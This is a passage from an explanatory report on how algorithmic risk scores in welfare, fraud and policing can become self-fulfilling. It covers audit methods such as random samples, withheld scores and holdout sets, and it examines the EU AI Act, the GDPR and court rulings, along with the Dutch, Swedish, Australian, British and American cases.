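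The same paper shows that two successive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. Group A's score rose by 10 points and then by 3, and dividing 3 by 10 gives the 0.3 in the example. An agency that has kept its old models, as Rotterdam may have, could try the same calculation. The result would be misleading if a recession or a new benefit rule had changed the outcomes between updates.

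### A random audit sample

To test for the detection route, in which a group has more recorded errors because officers check it more, the agency mixes a random audit sample with the flagged cases. Officers check every case equally thoroughly without knowing how it was chosen. If the agency's files show more errors among cleaners than among office managers, but the random sample shows equal error rates, the extra checks on cleaners explain the difference.

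The sample has to be large enough. Agencies usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the error rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140.

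| Error rates to tell apart | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |

If one group makes up a tenth of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 11,400 cases to include 1,140 of its members. Drawing a separate random sample from each group needs fewer cases.

In 2017, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency investigated 6,129 people who had applied for a benefit for parents who stay at home with sick children. It picked 1,047 of them at random and its machine-learning model picked the rest, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men. About 20% of applications in the agency's random checks contained a mistake. The random sample would easily have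 revealed a true rate of 30% for women if it included at least 290 people of each sex, but it could have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

The agency refused to release the data, but the reporters got them from its supervisory body. The agency also designed a fairness test with limits so wide that a model could flag nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. It has since suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

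An agency needs random checks to find out whether it is flagging the right people. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a simple rule to look for misuse of student grants. The rule gave higher risk scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, report that it put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, which went unnoticed for more than ten years. They tested software that searches for heavily flagged groups without using data on ethnicity, and it picked out students in vocational education who lived near their parents. Such software can show an agency which groups to examine, but a group that does break the rules more often would also stand out. After suspending the algorithm, the education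 minister had DUO choose home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. If officials record the results properly, these visits will show whether the flagged groups misuse grants more often than other students.

Random checks burden innocent people. At an error rate of 2%, about 1,117 of every 1,140 people checked have done nothing wrong. The agency can make the checks lighter by using documents it already holds, but it will then miss some errors, as the Dutch tax authority probably did when it sampled low-risk claims. The burden is easier to defend if the agency uses the results to stop needless investigations of people it would otherwise have flagged.

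A random audit also cannot detect whether the classification caused the error. If Ruth lost her flat because of a freeze and reported the move late, even a fair auditor will find a real error in her claim.

### Withholding the score

Testing the causal route requires an experiment. The software scores every claim, but staff can see only a randomly chosen set of the scores. After a year, officers check both groups equally thoroughly, and analysts compare people who had the same score. If 12% of high-scoring claims contain errors where staff saw the score and 8% where they did not, using the score caused a third of the errors in the first group. Without equal checks, the comparison could not distinguish the causal route from the detection route.

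By the formula above, this comparison needs about 880 high-scoring claims in each group. An agency that flags 1,000 claims a year and hides half of the flags would take almost two years to reach that number. About 70 incorrect claims would go undetected for longer than usual, although the final check should find them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a permanent version called a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of people whom staff handle without a score. Each time the agency updates its model, it trains the new model only on this group. People whom staff scored but left alone can't replace the group, because staff may have had reasons for leaving them alone.

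Withholding a useful medical score from a holdout set of patients puts them at a disadvantage, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout set the score becomes inaccurate for everybody. Under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so it is four times as high for eight times as many patients. With most alternatives, including retraining on everyone, the cost grows as fast as the population.

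In welfare the trade-off is different, because hiding a flag spares an innocent claimant an investigation but lets some overpayments continue. Hiding a score is harder to justify in child protection, because nobody can undo an injury to a child. But the teams without scores in the Colorado trial still read every report and could investigate any family, so hiding the scores was much easier to justify than forbidding staff to act would have been.

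Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a trial can give misleading results if a lottery decides, for each case, whether staff see a score. They discuss a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. Someone who sees scores half the time may ignore them for the sake of consistency, then rely on them once they appear in every case. The trial would then underestimate how much the score affects decisions in normal use. It could also overestimate the effect. Staff may pay less attention to warnings when they get too many or have seen several wrong ones, and a trial that hides half the scores shows them fewer warnings, including fewer wrong ones.

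The alternative is to give the score to some officers and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best test of whether a model is safe. It needs more cases because each officer has habits that affect all of their decisions. If officers handle 100 cases each and differences between officers account for only 1% of the variation in outcomes, the required number of cases roughly doubles, from 880 to about 1,750 per group.

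### Outcomes and evidence outside the agency's control

Hiding scores does not help if the recorded outcome is wrong. To detect this problem, analysts compare the scores with an outcome that the agency neither decides nor triggers, as Allegheny County did with hospital records. They should choose this outcome before seeing the results, and add one that the score should not predict, such as cancer in the county's test. A benefits agency could use employers' records of what people earned in each pay period. Appeals are a less reliable check because only some people appeal, and courts may share the agency's interpretation of the rules. For years, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the strict rule that the tax authority applied.

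The agency can also check the evidence behind its recorded outcomes. It draws a random sample of cases marked "incorrect", and someone who did not work on them notes the basis for each decision, which might be a document, the claimant's admission, a missed deadline or nothing at all. Suppose 40% of flagged claims are marked "incorrect", and only 110 of a random sample of 200 of these have evidence of a real error. The proven hit rate is then about 22% of flagged claims. The true rate may be higher, because some claimants who missed a deadline will also have been overpaid, but the agency should not count missed deadlines as proof that its flags work.

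Sweden's Social Insurance Agency estimated fraud by checking a random sample of applications and labelling as fraud every one with two or more wrongly paid days. Nobody had investigated whether the parents who applied meant to cheat. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule classified nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud, while a limit of four days would have classified just over 6% that way. The agency would not explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help fraudsters. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 suspected cases and reported 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Some parents who were not convicted may still have cheated, but the agency's estimate is not evidence that they did.

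Random sampling was therefore not enough. The sample fairly represented how often parents made mistakes, but the two-day rule classified some of those mistakes as fraud.

### Following people after a flag

To look for the causal route, the agency could also follow wrongly flagged people for two years and record rent arrears, lost jobs and later errors. A fair comparison group is hard to find because investigators have thoroughly checked the people they cleared but not the people who were never flagged, so the cleared group should contain fewer people with errors from the start.

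A better method is to compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. If the agency flags claims with scores above 0.80, people at 0.81 and 0.79 should be almost alike apart from the flag. Officers then check both groups in the same way. If those at 0.81 have more arrears, the flag probably caused financial harm. If they also make more errors, it was self-fulfilling. This method works only near the cut-off, and an agency may need years of data to have enough people there.

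Analysts can also recalculate later scores without the entries that the earlier flag produced. Allegheny County could do this. If many people then fall below the cut-off, the earlier flag was generating new ones.

Expiry dates on flags limit this kind of repetition. The agency deletes each flag after, say, 12 months unless it has new evidence that did not come from the extra checks. People on the Dutch tax authority's watch list stayed there for 4.8 years on average, and Chicago's police kept using scores that were years out of date. To test an expiry date, the agency can let a random half of its flags lapse after 12 months and the rest after 24, then check both groups equally. If the error rates are the same, the second year of flagging had no benefit. The drawback of expiry dates is that a few persistent cheats will escape extra checks for a while.

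Models also go out of date. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because the model was trained on data from before an organisation began helping people more effectively. Such a model can overestimate a person's risk even when their file is clean.

### What a small agency can do

A town that can check only 300 randomly chosen claims a year would need almost eight years to distinguish an error rate of 2% in one group from 4% in another. By then it would probably have changed the model, and perhaps the benefit rules. Towns that use the same software could pool their samples if their officers check claims in the same way and mean the same thing by "incorrect".

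Most agencies can trace 200 verdicts, which requires no new investigations. An agency could also test only for large differences, such as 20% versus 30%, which takes about 580 checks across two groups. An agency that cannot do even that has little basis for claiming that its score works better than a lottery, and it could choose cases at random, as DUO did.

### Does human review break the loop?

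Agencies often reply that a person makes the final decision. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because an investigator always decided the case. But the investigation is itself a burden, and according to Lighthouse Reports it can leave people without benefits they are entitled to. Women who had made no mistakes were 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as men who had made none. An investigator can clear these women, but does not see the men whose mistakes the model missed.

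Reviewers may also trust the score too much. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and look for familiar patterns of fraud. He regards this as a predictable result of working under pressure, and wants audits to examine how people use a tool as well as its accuracy. Staff can also lose trust in a tool. Raji and colleagues cite a hospital sepsis warning system with a reported AUC above 0.80. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised so many false alarms that staff came to distrust it. Such distrust weakens a feedback loop, but only because staff stop using the tool.

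The best evidence for human review is still the Colorado trial. The teams opened the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, and children did better even though the teams did not simply follow the scores. Grimon and Mills found the largest gains in complicated cases. They think it helped that the teams had details of the new report that the model did not have, and that they decided as a group. A fraud officer who works alone and sees only a flag and the records that produced it has neither advantage.

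An agency can test its reviewers by giving the same files to two groups of officers and telling only one group that the software flagged the files. If that group finds more errors, the flag is influencing their findings, and an officer from neither group can check whether the extra errors are real.

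## What the law requires, and who can enforce it

Most of the agencies described so far could choose whether to test their systems for self-fulfilling results. The European Union will restrict that choice from December 2027, when the main duties of its AI Act begin to apply to welfare, credit, policing and immigration. Laws on privacy, discrimination and fair procedure already apply, but most of them protect one person against one decision, and every decision in a feedback loop can look correct on its own.

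### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future input. Providers are the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed.

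Ruth's agency could avoid this clause by training its model once and using it unchanged for five years. The model's flags could still come true by any of the three routes, but it would not learn from the results. It is also unclear whether the clause covers models that staff retrain by hand, as Rotterdam's did every year. An agency could argue that each version stopped learning on the day of its release.

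Article 10 applies more widely, to every high-risk system trained on data. The provider must document where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure. It must also look for gaps and harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Rotterdam would have struggled to defend a dataset with 52 people under 27, and Ruth's agency could hardly defend one that sometimes records an unanswered letter as "claim incorrect".

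Article 10 addresses the detection and record routes fairly directly, but it does little about the causal route, where the recorded errors really happened.

*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a law student's thesis, argues that the Act is best understood as product-safety law. On this reading, the Act makes developers correct technical bias but is poorly suited to preventing discrimination, which is left to older laws. The Act has a similar weakness with the causal route, because the harm to Ruth depends on what the agency does with her score, and a company that sold the agency its software may not know that officers freeze payments.

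The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights is more promising here because it falls on the organisation that uses the system. It applies to public authorities and to anyone who uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. They must describe who will be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and arrangements for complaints. An honest assessment at Ruth's agency would have to consider what happens to tenants whose payments stop. But the agency makes this assessment before it first uses the system, when there are no results to examine. It must update the assessment if circumstances change, but it doesn't have to compare flagged claimants with similar people whose flags it ignored.

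### Systems outside the high-risk rules

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, reclaiming benefits, scoring creditworthiness, assessing the risk that an individual will offend, and examining visa applications. The list does not explicitly include the screening of child neglect reports. It also does not explicitly include place-based policing, because software like PredPol scores boxes on a map rather than people.

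A provider can claim an exemption if its system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Fraud-scoring systems that profile people therefore can't use the exemption. A welfare agency might still argue that the list does not cover a model that selects claims for review, because the model does not evaluate eligibility. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in the summer of 2026.

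Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The word "solely" makes the ban easier to avoid, because if staff reviewed the names on a list like Chicago's and added their own information, the police could argue that the predictions did not rest on profiling alone. The Act exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. This exception might cover a detective who has evidence against a man on the list, but it would hardly cover a visit to the man's home before any crime.

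Robodebt's averaging rule would probably not count as AI under the Act. The Act says an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Dividing $26,000 by 26 applies such a rule. The rule that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used to select students for checks would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. The distinction is harder to draw when officials write a scoring rule by hand but take its weights from a statistical analysis.

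### Sixteen months' delay

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which set out how providers can comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already used comply.

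Some of the amendments could help agencies find self-fulfilling classifications. They widen the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Without such data, an agency can easily overlook a disadvantage like the one DUO's rule caused for students with a migration background.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

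Organisations could often avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human somewhere in the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had rejected an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it. The ruling partly addresses King and Mertens' complaint about analysts who say that they only made a prediction.

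The SCHUFA ruling might also have affected the Dutch benefits system, where the government stressed that staff always decided whether a parent was entitled to benefits. A high score delayed the mother's payment before anyone had looked at her claim, and a court might treat that delay as an automated decision if it was serious enough. The ruling is less useful against the detection route. If a score only makes an officer search a file more thoroughly, the officer still makes the decision, and the errors in the file are real.

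On the same day, the court ruled that credit bureaus may not keep information from a public insolvency register for longer than the register does. Germany's register showed for six months that a court had released someone from their remaining debts, but SCHUFA kept the entry for three years. Shorter storage limits how long an old debt can make a new loan more expensive, but the American and Swedish evidence on deleted records suggests that it may do little to prevent default.

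In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how their data had led to the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

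Nadia could use this right to find out that an old missed payment had raised her interest rate, but not whether the higher rate made her more likely to default. No one can determine that from information about her alone.

The GDPR's data quality rules are more useful against the record route. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and delete them when they are no longer needed. In 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over its fraud register, partly because the register contained wrong and outdated entries that had been kept too long. A few months earlier it had fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits system. Both fines came years after the damage. Under the AI Act, each member state can decide how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

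### Two rulings against whole systems

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records from many agencies to identify people worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the district court in The Hague could not tell whether the software learned from data or applied fixed rules. In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify. The government did not appeal.

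The claimants won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The court also noted that the government had used SyRI only in "problem neighbourhoods", and saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, though it did not find that this had happened. This kind of challenge suits self-fulfilling classifications much better than an ordinary appeal does, because outsiders can seldom prove a loop while the agency keeps the data secret.

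In January 2025, South Africa's High Court declared unconstitutional several regulations for a monthly grant of 370 rand (about $23) for people in severe poverty, including those that authorised automated bank and database checks. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system checked applicants' bank accounts and treated any deposit as income, even if it was a loan or money meant for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online, and in many cases the regulations treated the automated result as final. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the government's appeal on 25 August 2026.

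The bank check is a clear example of the record route, because the file shows an income that nobody has established. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rand. That year's regulations had also lowered the income limit, so the checks cannot explain the whole fall. But anyone who judged need by the number of successful applications would have concluded that far fewer people were poor.

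### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). The Commission said people should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. An expert who read Robodebt's rules would soon have noticed the income averaging. The Commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2). Both recommendations would cover systems that apply fixed rules, which the EU's AI Act does not.

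Several of the Commission's less prominent recommendations are also relevant to self-fulfilling classifications. It wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise, which might have exposed Robodebt's forecast before it entered the budget. It also proposed a legal duty for departments to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

The government accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but has not implemented them, according to Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Australia's legislative drafters already advise that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision (OPC, *Instructor Guidance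 Note*, 2026). This is a useful safeguard, but parliament could still authorise a system that averages people's pay.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal data in significant automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a paper by the information regulator (OAIC), says this covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and programs that only help a person decide. However, the duty gives people no right to contest a decision or to learn that a computer made it. Since July 2026, Western Australia has gone further by requiring its public bodies to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain how the system works if asked, and let people request human intervention.

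Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a stricter federal bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision and tell people when they had automated one. Staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman could audit them. The bill would also create a public register. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own rules.

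*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, criticises the current federal AI policy mainly for omitting most automated decisions, which do not use AI. The paper describes how neither assessors nor reviewers in aged care could override the tool that calculates support packages. Reviewers could only reassess the person and enter the new answers in the same tool. If the tool applies a bad rule to correct answers, such a review will give the same result and seem to confirm it. Staff can now intervene when a result is "clearly incorrect", but Chaney considers this too narrow.

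### Current British and American rules

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The rules still apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. DWP's model for benefit advances probably falls outside them because an employee decides on each high-risk request. The ICO, the information regulator, must write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones's Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill proposed compulsory impact assessments for all public-sector algorithms.

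British equality law may be more useful. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. An agency that never checked for bias therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it has no evidence of it. But a feedback loop that harms people who work irregular hours, or people who have moved house twice, may not disadvantage any protected group.

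The United States has one of the clearest legal rules against the record route. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a federal agency that finds a discrepancy between two sets of records must normally verify it independently before cutting someone's benefits. It must also notify the person and let them contest the finding. A similar rule would have barred the Australian government from turning Owen's average income into a debt without checking when he earned the money. The Act has exceptions and does not cover every comparison a state makes with its own records.

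American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, and borrowers can dispute errors in their credit reports. Neither right helps a borrower whose report accurately records a default caused by an expensive loan. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages a group but no intent to discriminate is proven. The same month, the White House told federal agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI and to offer people an appeal. This instruction does not bind states or counties, which run systems like those in Michigan and Allegheny County.

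The US Constitution also guarantees welfare recipients a hearing before the government cuts off their benefits. Gilman considers these hearings vital but inadequate against automated systems, because each hearing deals with only one person and claimants cannot effectively challenge a system they are not allowed to examine. The right binds only the government, and private companies now run much of the fraud detection.

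### Who can see a loop

Suppose an agency wrongly marks 1,000 claims as incorrect. Fifty claimants appeal, and 40 win. Even if the agency corrects those 40 files, the other 960 claims will still be labelled incorrect in the training data. Someone who asked why 80% of the appeals succeeded might discover the problem, but the agency can also treat each case as an isolated mistake.

Appeals may reveal nothing on the detection route. If officers check one group four times as often and record only real errors, everyone who appeals should lose. Ruth would also lose an appeal over her late notice if she disputed only whether it was late. Someone has to compare people whom the agency treated differently to expose these two routes.

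| Who looks | What they can see | What they often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | The disputed file, or the rules behind the whole system if someone challenges them | People who never appeal, and real errors that only extra checks revealed |
| Ombudsmen | Patterns in complaints and internal documents | People who do not complain |
| Auditors | Results, costs and selection methods across many files | Harm that happens outside the agency's records |
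| Data protection authorities | What data the agency holds, where they came from and how it uses them | Whether an accurate entry exists because of an earlier flag |
| Public registers | That a system exists and what it is for | Anything the agency leaves out |

Auditors are best placed to find the detection route because they can examine selection across a whole programme. Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the city's model without waiting for a recipient to win a case. But auditors who only check whether staff followed the procedure will repeat the mistake of Australia's Ombudsman, who confirmed that Robodebt's software had calculated correctly.

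The AI Act will give regulators some of the access they need. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, will be able to inspect a high-risk system's training data and, if necessary, its source code. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights will be able to request documents and, if those are not enough, ask for tests of the system. To check whether a score helped cause the outcome it predicted, a regulator would also need records of what happened to people after they were scored, such as rent arrears or lost jobs.

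Public registers are valuable mainly because people cannot challenge a system they don't know exists. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at the websites of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed in their official publications that they were using automation. Two others probably were without saying so, and the regulator could not tell whether the remaining 17 were. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will be public, as the guide *Chapter VIII* explains, but systems for policing and migration will go in a restricted section that only authorities can read. Register entries also seldom include results, so journalists could learn from one that a model uses age and address, but not how many people it wrongly flagged.

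### The case against heavier duties

Opponents of stricter rules say that such rules make useful systems more expensive and delay them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only gave the EU more time. The industry group techUK supported Britain's looser rules, pointing out that most automated decisions are low-risk, such as faster logins and initial credit checks. Heavy paperwork would be especially hard for small agencies. Even Chaney concedes that a right to review could produce a flood of requests, and that publishing algorithms could help people cheat.

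Delaying a fraud model for legal assessments can also cost money, and the amount depends on how much more fraud the model would stop than the agency's existing method. Suppose that each month the model would stop 500 fraudulent payments of £600, and that the assessments take six months. If the agency made no checks in the meantime, the delay would cost £1.8 million. If its existing method, with the same number of checks, would stop 300 of those payments each month, the delay would cost £720,000. An agency that has never compared its model with another method cannot say which figure is closer, so even the case against regulation requires some testing.

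Robodebt is the strongest reply on cost, because it lost more than it saved and then led to compensation worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A model that offers people unclaimed benefits needs less scrutiny than one that cuts off money they need for rent. Chaney proposes matching the safeguards to the risk and exempting some low-risk decisions from review. The danger that people will use a formula to cheat is a reason to keep it from the public, but not from auditors or courts.

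Heavy duties that apply only to AI could also lead an agency to avoid the paperwork by replacing its model with a few handwritten rules as crude as Robodebt's, which would make claimants no safer.
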